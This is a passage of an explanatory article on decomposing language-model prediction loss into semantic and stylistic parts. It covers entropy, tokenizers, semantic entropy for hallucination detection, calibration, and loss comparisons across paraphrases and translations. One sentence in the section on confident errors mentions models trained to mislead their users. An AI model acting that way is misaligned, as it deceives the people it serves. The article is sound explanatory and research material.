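# Decomposing language-model prediction loss into stylistic and semantic components

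## What prediction loss measures and how it could be split

Given any passage, a language model assigns each token in a fixed vocabulary a probability of coming next. Tokens are usually words, pieces of words, or punctuation marks. Developers train the model on a very large body of writing, adjusting it until it gives high probability to the tokens that do come next, and they track its progress with one number, the prediction loss.

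Prediction loss reflects how well a model predicts both what a writer will say and how the writer will word it. The next sentence of a news report is hard to predict partly because nobody knows what the reporter is about to say, and partly because the reporter could say it in many ways. When a model's loss falls, it may have improved at either kind of prediction or both. The difference matters to anyone who wants to use loss to oversee powerful models. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes loss as a measure that rival developers could share when they set safety standards. An overseer would presumably want to know whether a lower loss reflects more knowledge of the world or better prediction of wording. There is no standard method for telling these apart, but any method has to be consistent with some short arithmetic, which begins with the loss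 of a sentence.

### The loss of one sentence

The loss on a single token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. A token with probability 1 has zero loss, and the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given "I really like", the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and it assigns one to every other token in the sentence based on the words before it. The loss of the sentence is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities.

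Suppose each word is one token and the model gave "I" a probability of 0.05, "really" 0.02, "like" 0.25 and "chocolate" 0.01 (the numbers are invented). The four losses are 2.996, 3.912, 1.386 and 4.605 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. They add up to 12.899 nats, or 3.225 per token. The exponential of that average is the perplexity, here about 25, which means that on average the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely tokens each time. Researchers also call the average loss cross-entropy or log-perplexity, and the loss of a single token its surprisal. In compression terms, the total loss is a code length, because a good compression scheme built on the model would need about 12.899 nats (18.6 bits) to store the sentence.

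A model can do well on text it was trained on by memorising it, so developers measure loss on held-out text, which they keep out of training. The choice of held-out text varies considerably. *Byte Language Models* (2026) uses 18,523 documents from web pages, books, Reddit, Wikipedia, code and academic papers. OpenAI scored 13 of its models on one fixed set of held-out data from its own codebase, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). These were base models, which are trained only to predict text and have not gone through the later stages of training that produce an assistant.

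### The part that no model can remove

Imagine a perfect predictor, one whose probabilities matched exactly how often writers continue each passage in each way. It would still suffer loss, because writers have choices. The entropy of a distribution is the average loss a predictor would suffer on text drawn from that same distribution, and the perfect predictor's average loss is the entropy of the text itself. A real model does worse than this, by an amount that statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

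expected loss = entropy of the text + KL divergence between text and model

The second term is the model's error. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the model's probabilities match the true ones. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) stresses that the first term depends only on the data.

Only the total loss can be observed. Arora and Goyal (2023) point out in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* that nobody can tell, at least without asking humans, how much of the loss on a given word is inherent in the language and how much comes from the model's errors. Similarly, according to *What Kind of Language Is Hard to Language-Model?* (2019), if one sentence has a higher loss than another, either it contains more information or the model was worse at predicting it.

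In 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated the entropy of English by having people guess the next letter of passages. He arrived at roughly 1 bit per character, compared with the 4.8 bits that an alphabet of 26 letters and a space could carry. *Entropy of Ukrainian* (Lavreniuk, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) repeated the experiment in Ukrainian with 184 volunteers and got about 1.2 bits per character. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) used a large open language model instead of people. It measured 2.56 nats per token over 925 stories from Reddit, which is close to Shannon's figure at three to four characters per token. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) used the lowest loss that any model in its collection achieved as an estimate of the entropy,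 and got about 0.71 bits per byte on its own texts.

But all of these are upper bounds, because no human or machine can guess better than a perfect predictor. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, had four models predict the next token from increasingly long stretches of web text. The loss per character was still falling slowly at around 10,000 characters of context, with no sign of a plateau. They consider this consistent with an old conjecture that the entropy per character might approach zero as texts get longer. In their data, however, poetry did seem to level off.

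So we can't tell from a loss of 2.56 nats how far a model is from perfect prediction. But if two models score the same large body of text, the entropy term is the same for both, whatever its value, and the difference between their losses estimates the difference between their errors.

### Tokens and bytes

Average loss per token depends partly on the tokenizer, the program that cuts the text into tokens, and different models' tokenizers can cut the same text differently. Suppose a second model's tokenizer splits "chocolate" in the earlier example sentence into two tokens. If this model gives the sentence the same total probability, its total loss is still 12.899 nats, but dividing by five tokens instead of four gives 2.580 per token instead of 3.225. The second model looks better even though it predicted the sentence no better. *Objective vs. Search* (Yavuz, Meister and Pimentel, 2026) likewise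 states that perplexity per token is biased against tokenizers that produce shorter sequences.

The usual remedy is to divide the total loss by the number of bytes, the units in which a computer stores text. The sentence has 23 bytes however it is split into tokens, so both models score 0.81 bits per byte. Multiplying a loss per token in nats by the number of tokens per byte and dividing by the natural logarithm of 2 gives the loss in bits per byte.

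thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that OpenAI's published chart may not correct for the company's change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the newer tokenizer splits the same code into fewer tokens, then without a correction the later models would look worse than they are.

Dividing by bytes does not completely remove the tokenizer's effect, however. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) considers models that have learned nothing and give every token in the vocabulary the same probability. With a vocabulary of the 256 possible bytes, such a model scores 8 bits per byte on any text. With a standard vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens, it scores 3.24 on English web pages, and with about a million tokens, 3.93. Tokenizer vocabularies are built from strings that are common in real text, so they already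 contain information about English. As a result, even a model that gives all tokens equal probability assigns higher probability to common text than to gibberish.

Loss per byte gives the same score to any two systems that assign every text the same probability, which its users need, but it does not isolate what training added. Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that no metric can score such systems equally, isolate what training added, and also reserve its best expected score for the true distribution. To separate the loss into components, it is safest to split a text's total loss first and then divide each component by the number of bytes.

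### Splitting the loss of a text

Two different strings can have the same meaning. A text's surface form is its exact string of words and punctuation, and a meaning class is the set of strings that have the same meaning in a given context. If *x* is a text and *m* is its meaning, the probability p(*m*) is the sum of the probabilities of all the strings in that meaning class.

Suppose that the text fixes its meaning, so that nobody could take *x* to mean anything but *m*. Then the probability of the text is the same as the probability of the text together with its meaning, and the product rule gives p(*x*) = p(*m*) × p(*x* | *m*), where the last factor is the probability of this wording given that meaning. Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum:

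−log p(*x*) = −log p(*m*) − log p(*x* | *m*)

The first term on the right is the semantic component, the loss from failing to predict the meaning. The second is the stylistic component, the loss from failing to predict the wording given the meaning. The split is exact and requires no assumptions about the model's internals.

In a toy example, someone asks a language model for the capital of France, and it has only five possible answers. Three mean Paris, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, so p(Paris) is 0.8. The other two mean Lyon, so p(Lyon) is 0.2.

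| Answer | Probability | Loss (nats) | Semantic component | Stylistic component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0.40 | 0.916 | 0.223 | 0.693 |
| "It's Paris" | 0.20 | 1.609 | 0.223 | 1.386 |
| "The capital is Paris" | 0.20 | 1.609 | 0.223 | 1.386 |
| "Lyon" | 0.15 | 1.897 | 1.609 | 0.288 |
| "It's Lyon" | 0.05 | 2.996 | 1.609 | 1.386 |

The sentence "The capital is Paris" has a loss of 1.609 nats, of which 0.223 comes from the meaning and 1.386 from the wording. The model gave the answer a high probability, but gave this phrasing of it a much lower one. "Lyon" has a slightly higher loss of 1.897, most of which comes from the meaning. Someone who saw only the totals would think the two answers were almost equally likely, and would miss that the model gives Paris four times the probability of Lyon when wording is set aside.

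Averaged over the model's own answers, the loss is 1.445 nats, of which 0.500 is semantic and 0.944 is stylistic. The semantic part is the model's semantic entropy, which is its uncertainty about which meaning class an answer will fall into.

The stylistic and semantic components can each contain both entropy from human writing and error from the model. In special cases, the stylistic component is all entropy and the semantic component is all error. Suppose that real writers always know the answer is Paris and use the three wordings in the proportions 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The toy model's expected loss on their answers is then 1.263 nats. The semantic part, 0.223, is all error because the writers' meaning never varies. The stylistic part, 1.040, is all entropy because the model has the proportions of the wordings exactly right. If the model became certain that Paris is the capital of France,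 its loss would fall by only 18 percent, from 1.263 to 1.040 nats.

The derivation also relied on each text having only one possible meaning, but many texts are ambiguous. For example, "She walked to the bank" could be about money or a river. The right side of the equation then needs an extra term, log p(*m* | *x*), which is negative whenever the reader can't be certain of the meaning. The two components therefore add up to more than the loss, and the difference is the size of this term.

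Schaeffer and Koyejo come closest to this split in published work, applying the product rule to multiple-choice questions. They divide the loss on the correct answer into three terms: a format term for answering with one of the listed options, a decision term for picking the right option, and a rendering term for producing the exact string. The decision term is semantic, the rendering term is stylistic, and the format term mixes the two, because a correct answer worded differently from the listed options counts as a format failure. In their tests each option is a single string, so the rendering term is zero and they can compute the other two exactly.

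They split the loss this way for 49 trained models. The models formed two sets, with the tokenizer varying within each, and were tested on four benchmarks with two scoring methods. In all sixteen combinations of set, benchmark and scoring method, the format term accounted for more of the difference in loss between tokenizers than the decision term did. This shows fairly directly that loss can change for reasons that have little to do with which answer a model favours. However, the comparison covers only changes of tokenizer, so it does not show whether increasing a model's size or training would produce the same pattern.

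Schaeffer and Koyejo have a short proof that the loss cannot be changed to ignore wording if only the true distribution over strings is to get the best score. Compare the toy model with a twin that swaps two of its probabilities, giving "Paris" 0.2 and "The capital is Paris" 0.4. Both models give the answer Paris a total probability of 0.8, so a score that ignores wording must be the same for both. But if people word their answers as the toy model predicts, any score that is best only for the true distribution must be better for the toy model than for its twin. The semantic component therefore has to be a second measurement, made on meaning classes, alongside the loss on exact text.

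### Splitting the loss of a single token

Loss accumulates token by token, so it would be convenient to know which tokens carry the semantic part. Write *h* for the text so far, including the question, and *w* for the next token. There are two ways to write the joint probability of the token and the eventual meaning:

p(*w* | *h*) × p(*m* | *h*, *w*) = p(*m* | *h*) × p(*w* | *m*, *h*)

Solve for p(*w* | *h*) and take negative logarithms:

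−log p(*w* | *h*) = −log p(*w* | *m*, *h*) + [log p(*m* | *h*, *w*) − log p(*m* | *h*)]

The first term on the right is the stylistic component, which measures how surprising the token is to someone who already knows what the speaker means. The bracketed term is the semantic component, which measures how far the token shifts the probability of the meaning. Over a whole text the brackets telescope, because each one starts where the previous one ended. If the text determines its meaning, they add up to −log p(*m*), as before.

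In the toy model, with words as tokens, the first word of "It's Lyon" has a probability of 0.25 and a loss of 1.386. The probability that the answer is Lyon is 0.2 before "It's" and 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.2 after it. Because "It's" gives no information about the answer, its whole loss is stylistic. The next word, "Lyon", has a loss of 1.609, all of it semantic. So far, this matches the intuition that "It's" is a matter of style and "Lyon" is the substance of the answer.

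"The capital is Paris" differs because only one of the five answers begins with "The", and it names Paris. Once that word appears, the probability of Paris rises from 0.8 to 1. The full semantic component of 0.223 nats therefore falls on "The", as does the full stylistic component of 1.386 nats. The remaining words, including "Paris", have a probability of 1 and no loss. The semantic component falls on whichever word first determines the answer, which may not be the word a reader would pick out as informative.

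The semantic part of a token's loss is negative when the token lowers the probability of the meaning the speaker goes on to express. For example, the toy model could instead give "Paris" probability 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.1, "The capital is Paris" 0.2, "Lyon" 0.05 and "It's Lyon" 0.15. The total probability of Paris is still 0.8, but it drops to 0.4 after "It's". In the answer "It's Paris", the semantic part of "It's" is therefore log 0.4 − log 0.8, or −0.693 nats. The next word, "Paris", has a semantic part of 0.916 nats, and the two sum to 0.223, as before. Averaged over the words that could come next for a given meaning, though, the semantic part is never negative.

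Psycholinguists have been dividing the surprisal of single words into parts for some time. *Syntactic Surprisal From Neural Models Predicts, But Underestimates, Human Processing Difficulty* (2022) separates surprise at a word's grammatical role from surprise at the word itself. A rare noun such as "microbe" can be surprising even where the grammar makes a noun likely. Li and Futrell (2024), in *Decomposition of surprisal*, separate a shallow stage of processing from a deep one to predict two different electrical responses in readers' brains. Neither division separates meaning from wording, but both show that a word's loss can have parts that behave differently.

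### What a split needs

The split is easy to calculate for five possible answers but hard for real text. The first difficulty is deciding when two strings mean the same thing. The toy example assumed that "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" do. They probably do as replies to that question, although one is curter, but a bare name and a full sentence are not interchangeable elsewhere. The total loss does not depend on how strings are grouped by meaning, but the size of each component does. If all five answers are in one class, "names a French city", the semantic component is zero for each of them, whereas if every string has its own class, the stylistic component is zero.

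The split also requires a way to add up the probabilities of all the wordings in a class. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 possible ten-token strings. Schaeffer and Koyejo confine their exact split to multiple choice because, on open-ended tasks, too many strings reach the same outcome to sum. Missing even a few wordings can distort the split. For example, if an analyst forgot that the model might answer "It's Paris", the probability of Paris would appear to be 0.6, and "The capital is Paris" would seem to have a semantic component of 0.511 and a stylistic one of 1.099. These still add up to 1.609, so checking the total would not reveal the mistake.

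The relationship between loss and benchmark scores can depend heavily on the text chosen to measure loss. Schaeffer and Koyejo show this with models that had the same layers and training documents but different tokenizers. Lower loss on a broad held-out mixture went with higher scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a rank correlation of −0.65. For loss on multilingual text and scores on MBPP, a set of programming problems, the correlation was +0.36, so models with higher loss tended to score higher. A split computed on OpenAI's code would not automatically carry over to news reports or medical advice.

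Researchers have mostly worked around these difficulties. One approach is to sample many short answers from a model, pool those that agree in meaning, and estimate the class probabilities from the pools. Another avoids the sum by comparing texts that have the same meaning. "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" share the same semantic component, whatever it is, so the gap of 0.693 nats between their losses must be stylistic. Comparisons of paraphrases, translations and rewritten documents all use this subtraction, and they are reliable only to the extent that the meaning stayed the same. A related method tests knowledge instead of style by checking whether a fact stays probable when the question or sentence is reworded.

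It takes less work to leave the text unchanged and sort its tokens into groups, such as names and nouns versus words like "the" and "is", or words that an earlier passage supplied versus words that it did not. But a token's group can be a poor guide to the information it carries, as in the toy model, where "The" carried the answer and "Paris" added nothing. Comparing one model before and after further training cancels the unknown entropy of the text, though the remaining change in error may itself be part semantic and part stylistic. Theorists can avoid the measurement by defining a source of text in which form and knowledge are separate from the start, but this assumes a division that data alone do not determine. Some experiments look for text whose wording affects a model in ways that its meaning would not explain.

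## Grouping answers by meaning

Researchers often give a language model a multiple-choice test by computing the probability of each listed option and taking the most probable one as the model's answer. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) show in *Surface Form Competition* that wording can distort the result, using a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The only sensible option listed is "whirlpool bath", but "bathtub" and "a bathtub" are also right, and a model is much more likely to produce them. These unlisted answers take up probability, so a poor option such as "puddle" can beat "whirlpool bath". Holtzman and colleagues call this surface form competition.

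The same thing can happen without a list. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.25, "It's Paris" 0.20, "The capital is Paris" 0.15 and "Lyon" 0.40. "Lyon" is the most probable string, but the three strings that mean Paris have a total probability of 0.60.

To correct for competition, Holtzman and colleagues divide each option's probability by the probability of the same option after a generic prompt, such as "? the answer is:". "Whirlpool bath" is a rare phrase in both settings, so its rarity roughly cancels. In terms of the split, each of the two probabilities is the probability of a meaning times the probability of a wording given that meaning. If the model's preferences among wordings are the same with and without the question, the wording factors cancel and leave

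p(*m* | question) / p(*m* | generic prompt)

On that assumption, the correction removes the stylistic component. The remaining score is the factor by which the question raised the probability of the meaning, not the probability itself. A meaning that rises from 0.01 to 0.1 scores 10, while one that rises from 0.5 to 0.8 scores 1.6.

With the largest GPT-3 model, the correction raised accuracy from 33.2 to 58.0 percent on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and from 61.0 to 66.7 percent on CommonsenseQA. It lowered accuracy from 73.5 to 63.3 percent on the easier part of ARC, another science test. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that competition is harmless when the total probability of all unlisted strings is smaller than the gap between the top two options, because reassigning that probability could not change which option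 wins. Getting a model to put more probability on the listed options doesn't reliably make it more accurate, so competition cannot be the only reason models pick wrong options.

### Semantic entropy

Dividing by a prior avoids adding up the wordings of an answer. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, estimate the sum instead, by sampling. They put the same question to a model several times, drawing each answer at random according to the model's probabilities. They then group the answers by meaning. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, and two answers go in the same group if each entails the other in the context of the question. A smaller language model, trained to recognise entailment, makes these judgements. It compares each new answer with one member of every existing group, and an answer that matches none starts a group of its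 own. Finally, they add up the probabilities within each group and take the entropy of the totals:

semantic entropy = −Σ p(*m*) log p(*m*)

In their example, a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over strings is 0.94 nats. Merging the first two answers reduces it to 0.33.

The difference between the two figures is the average uncertainty about wording once the meaning is fixed. In the toy model from the previous section, semantic entropy includes the 0.500 nats of uncertainty about meaning but not the 0.944 nats about wording.

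Kuhn and colleagues wanted a way to flag answers likely to be wrong. When they sampled ten answers per trivia question from a 30-billion-parameter model, the answers had an average of 3.89 distinct meanings for questions the model got wrong and 1.89 for those it got right. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues ran a larger test in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024). They targeted confabulations, wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. They used six chat or instruction-following models and five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, Google searches and school mathematics. They withheld background passages because the models made too few mistakes to study when given them. For each question they drew ten answers to compute the entropy and one more, at a setting that favours likely tokens,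 to grade as right or wrong.

Their main score, the AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer receives higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.698 |
| Entropy over exact strings | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal state | 0.687 |

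The most important comparison is between semantic entropy and entropy over exact strings, because the two methods use the same samples and differ mainly in how they group them. Removing uncertainty about wording helped predict errors, which suggests that it is a weaker sign of error than uncertainty about meaning.

These entropies differ slightly from those in the toy example. Farquhar and colleagues average the log probability over an answer's tokens instead of summing it, so that long answers do not look uncertain just because they are long. They acknowledge that this has little theoretical justification, and the parts no longer add up to the total. Their discrete version ignores token probabilities and uses the share of samples in each group. It stays closer to the definition and detected errors about as well.

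Longer texts need more preparation. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people, which contained 150 factual claims, 45 of them false. Sampling a sentence again would not have tested a claim, since one version might describe the person's family and the next their profession. So for each claim, they had a model write questions that the claim could answer, sampled new answers, and averaged the semantic entropy over the questions. This identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether they were true. Ordinary prose, which makes up most of the text on which developers measure loss, needs similar preparation.

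### From sampled answers to the loss on a text

Semantic entropy differs from the semantic component of a loss because it depends only on the model's own answers, while the loss also depends on text that someone else wrote. In the toy model, the semantic component depends on whether the answer in the text is Paris or Lyon, but the semantic entropy is the same either way. Semantic entropy equals the average semantic component only if meanings occur in real text as often as the model predicts.

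Dai, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SePer*, come closer to measuring the semantic component. They sample answers, group them by meaning, and add up the probabilities of the groups that match a reference answer. The negative logarithm of this total probability estimates the semantic component of the reference answer's loss. Dai and colleagues judge whether a retrieved document is useful by measuring how much this probability rises when the model can read the document.

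But the samples contain only a few of the possible wordings. Kuhn and colleagues point out that an entropy is easier to estimate than the total probability of one answer. Entropy is an average over what the model tends to produce, which samples capture well, but they often miss what the model rarely produces. If the correct meaning has a probability of 0.01, ten samples will miss it about 90 percent of the time, making its estimated probability zero and the estimated loss infinite. Sampling therefore works worst on texts whose meaning had a low probability under the model, which contribute most to the semantic component.

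Small samples also bias the entropy estimate downward. Ten samples from the toy model will all be Paris about one time in nine, giving an estimate of zero. The discrete estimate averages 0.443 nats over all possible sets of ten, instead of 0.500. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, found the same bias in five real models when they compared small samples with samples of 100, and using the token probabilities did not remove it. Under a simple assumption about how common different meanings are, they expect ten samples to miss at least one meaning whenever the possible answers have more than four.

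Their correction comes from ecology, where researchers estimate the number of unseen species from the number seen only once. On biomedical questions answered by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it cut the mean squared error of the ten-sample estimate from 1.68 to 0.80, which is still considerable. If an analyst subtracts an underestimated semantic entropy from an accurate total, the missing part will appear as uncertainty about wording.

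### What counts as the same meaning

All of this depends on the rule for grouping answers. Kuhn and colleagues checked theirs against 300 hand-labelled examples from each of two sets of questions and found it about 93 percent accurate on one set and 95 percent on the other. When they made the sampling much more random, many answers became nonsense and accuracy fell to 61 percent.

*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) tested entailment models on harder cases, using pairs of correct answers that differed greatly in length, such as "It is Paris." and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris." The average similarity was only 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 0.27 when a full sentence was compared with a bare name. So an entailment model can count a difference in style as a difference in meaning, which grouping is supposed to prevent.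 General-purpose tools for comparing sentences had the opposite problem, giving an average similarity of 0.91 to answers that contradicted each other on the one fact that mattered.

Other cases are hard even for a person. "Paris, France" entails "Paris", but the reverse doesn't strictly hold, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The two answers are the same if the question is about the capital of France, but may not be if it is about where someone was born. Farquhar and colleagues report a similar problem with partial answers. When the question was when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes gave 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. Their rule put these in separate groups, so the model appeared uncertain even though its answers were compatible. Separating them would have been reasonable if the question had been about the exact day.

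A looser rule would merge such answers. *Addressing Uncertainty in LLMs to Enhance Reliability in Generative AI* (2024) argues that entailment in one direction is enough when one answer only adds information to another. Farquhar and colleagues also accept one-way entailment in their biography experiment, as long as neither answer contradicts the other.

Meaning classes require a transitive relation: if A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A must mean the same as C. Matching by one-way entailment is not transitive. "Paris, France" matches "Paris", and "Paris" matches "Paris, Texas", but the first and last are different cities. The result can therefore depend on the order of the samples. If "Paris" comes first and later answers are compared with it, all three join one group and the discrete semantic entropy is zero. If "Paris" comes last, the other two have already formed separate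 groups, "Paris" joins one of them, and the entropy is 0.637 nats. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that even their two-way rule is not perfectly transitive in practice, because the entailment model makes mistakes, but they saw no noticeable problem from this.

Giving each answer a label and grouping answers with matching labels guarantees transitivity. *A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* (2025) suggests a similar method for question answering, counting two answers as equivalent if a language model gives them identical scores. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) fixes the possible meanings in advance and tracks any probability that fits none of them. Someone still has to decide whether the label for the BSkyB answer should be a year or a date.

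Better grouping helps detect errors. Hoche and colleagues trained a model to compare answers in light of the question, using sampled answers that another model had marked right or wrong. They treated all correct answers to a question as having the same meaning. When the trained model was used to compare answers, the best method reached an average AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the strongest existing method. Their assumption suits questions with a single right answer, but it would merge "Africa" and "Asia" as answers to "Name a continent".

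### Calibration over meanings

Grouping answers gives each meaning a probability, but those probabilities may not be calibrated. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, 70 percent of the answers to which it gives a 70 percent probability should be correct. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) asked whether models are calibrated on meanings when training has scored them only on tokens. They sampled 50 answers to each question and used a language model to reduce most of them to short labels, though a simple text search was enough for some mathematics answers. They took the share of the most common label as the tested model's confidence.

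Nakkiran and colleagues explain why ordinary training might produce calibration over meanings. Suppose a model gives its most probable answer a probability of 0.7 on a set of questions but is right on only 60 percent of them. Scaling down every wording of that answer by the same factor, until the total is 0.6, and scaling up everything else would lower the average loss by 0.023 nats per question. The relative probabilities of the wordings within each meaning would not change, so the whole gain would be in the semantic component. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind can lower its loss. The proof works for any way of grouping the answers.

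The rest of their argument is partly conjecture. They assume that training finds improvements that are easy for the model to learn, and that this improvement is easy to learn if the model can predict which meaning it will express before it starts to write. More than 650 experiments, on trivia and mathematics with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, support this. Base models that answered directly were nearly all well calibrated, whether they replied in a word or a sentence. When they reasoned step by step through mathematics problems, which made the answer hard to predict at the start, they became underconfident.

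A model can be well calibrated without being accurate, though. If it gives each of four answers a probability of 0.25 and is right a quarter of the time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities give no information about which answer is correct. Among the base models that answered directly, Nakkiran and colleagues found no correlation between accuracy and calibration error.

Post-training often worsens the calibration. Many of the instruction-following models in these experiments were overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues also compared three versions of one Mistral model. The base version and one trained to imitate example answers were better calibrated than a third, which was further trained on preferences between pairs of answers. This fits the theory, since imitation still minimises prediction loss and preference training does not. However, the comparison covers only one family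 of models, and *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), summarising earlier studies, attributes the damage to imitation and reinforcement learning together. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) cites evidence that rewarding a model only for correct answers also worsens calibration. It proposes an additional reward for agreement among a model's correct answers and disagreement among its incorrect ones.

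This makes the semantic component harder to use as a measure of knowledge. Suppose a model chooses between two meanings, gives its top choice a probability of 0.6, and is right 60 percent of the time. Its average semantic loss is 0.673 nats. If post-training raises its confidence to 0.95 without changing any of its top choices, the loss nearly doubles to 1.229 nats, even though those choices are as accurate as before.

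### Confident errors

Low semantic entropy means only that a model's answers mostly agree with one another. If the toy model gave Lyon a probability of 0.8 and Paris 0.2, instead of the reverse, the semantic entropy would still be 0.500 nats, but the semantic component of the loss on a text that says Paris would rise from 0.223 to 1.609 nats. Detecting this error requires a text that contains the right answer.

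*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Models learn these misconceptions from human writing and repeat them consistently. Average semantic entropy was 0.060 for correct answers and 0.115 for incorrect ones, with an AUROC of only 0.58. Farquhar and colleagues had already excluded such errors from the scope of their method, along with cases where training has taught a model to mislead its users.

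Consistent errors can also occur when a model has the relevant knowledge. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found that 10 to 40 percent of false answers to questions the models could answer correctly were given with high certainty. *HACK* (2025) reports 9 to 43 percent across several models and measures of certainty. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) points out that a model whose samples all make the same mistake has a semantic entropy of zero but may still give low probability to the tokens it produces, which could in principle expose the error. But if the model puts all its probability on one meaning, any remaining uncertainty is about wording, and that uncertainty can be just as high for a true answer as for a false one.

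## Comparing paraphrases and translations of the same text

Sampling and grouping answers works for short replies to a question, but developers mostly measure loss on longer text that somebody has already written. For such text, researchers can compare a model's loss on two versions with the same meaning, such as a sentence and its translation. Researchers who evaluate models across languages have done this for years, and in 2026 they disagreed about whether the two losses should be equal.

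The argument for equality has three steps:

1. A sentence and a faithful translation have the same meaning.
2. Texts with the same meaning contain the same information.
3. Equally good models should therefore have the same expected loss on both.

*What Kind of Language Is Hard to Language-Model?* relied on this reasoning in 2019 to compare models of different languages.

The word "information" has two senses here. In the everyday sense, it means the content of a text. Step 2 is then true, but step 3 doesn't follow, because the loss also depends on the wording. In Shannon's sense, it means the negative log probability of the text, which makes step 3 true but step 2 false whenever one wording is more common than another. The mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov separated the two in the 1960s, according to *The Question of Studying Information Entropy in Poetic Texts* (2023). He divided the entropy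 of speech into semantic information and "residual entropy", the freedom to express the same content in different ways.

### Four German versions of each sentence

Poelman and de Lhoneux (2026), in *Form and Meaning in Intrinsic Multilingual Evaluations*, object that matching two texts in meaning does not remove their differences in form. To test this, they took about 2,000 English news sentences, each with four German versions written by people. Two were independent translations, and the other two were paraphrases of those translations, worded as differently from them as possible.

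The researchers trained small models on the proceedings of the European Parliament: an English model and a German one with about 143 million parameters each, and a multilingual one with 279 million. The paraphrase test uses three of the study's six measures: loss per token, bits per character, and a score based on how highly the model ranked each correct token. For each sentence, they checked whether the English result fell between the lowest and highest results for its German versions. If it did, the choice of German version would decide which language looked easier to predict.

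The English version's loss per token fell between the lowest and highest German values for 47 percent of sentences under the separate models and 51 percent under the multilingual one. The results for bits per character were no better, at 50 and 52 percent. If the five results for each sentence were in random order, the figure would be 60 percent, so comparisons of single sentences were only a little more orderly than chance.

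Averages over the whole set varied less. With the separate models, the four German versions had average losses of 6.43 to 6.64 nats per token, all below the English figure of 6.91. Poelman and de Lhoneux then put the lowest-loss German version of each sentence into one set and the highest-loss version into another. These sets averaged 5.89 and 7.23, so German looked easier than English in the first and harder in the second.

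That shows how much wording can matter, but it exaggerates the practical risk, since nobody would choose test sentences by the model's own scores. The models were also weak. A loss of 6.91 nats per token is a perplexity of about 1,000, so much of the variation may be model error. Poelman and de Lhoneux argue that larger models would change the values without removing the inconsistency.

### Total loss on translations

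*Apples to Apples?* (2026) argues that losses can be compared between languages if researchers add up the loss over each sentence instead of dividing it by tokens, bytes or characters. Its first experiment used 50 small models, one for each combination of ten languages and five vocabulary sizes, all trained on translations of the same texts. Loss per token had a strong negative rank correlation with the number of tokens (−0.93), as did bits per byte with the number of bytes (−0.94). Total loss per sentence had no significant correlation with either count.

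A test on BLOOM, a multilingual model that saw little Russian in training, gave a similar result. Of four languages, Russian had the lowest loss per token because the tokenizer split it into many small pieces. But the larger a language's share of the training data, the lower its total loss.

*Apples to Apples?* also repeats the German experiment with only the two independent translations. English had a lower total loss than either German translation, and lower even than a set made from the lower-loss translation of each sentence. The ranking was unstable in random samples of 1 to 100 sentences but settled at around 500.

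*Apples to Apples?* leaves out the paraphrases, arguing that they often differ in meaning. "Do you know how to play chess?" is about knowledge of the rules, while "Can you play chess?" could also be about whether there is a board or whether now is a suitable time. Translators have less freedom because they must stay close to the source. The paper therefore sees no theoretical reason to expect the losses of two paraphrases to be closer than those of a sentence and its translation. It concedes that including the paraphrases might have brought the loss of the lowest-loss German set below that of English.

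A larger sample stabilizes the ranking by averaging out chance differences in wording. It does not remove a difference that affects every sentence, such as a translator's preference for long constructions. The stable ranking could reflect how well each model learned its language, how much freedom of wording each language allows, or both. *Apples to Apples?* acknowledges that total loss mixes these two factors, but considers total loss the least biased of the measures in common use.

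### What the difference in loss measures

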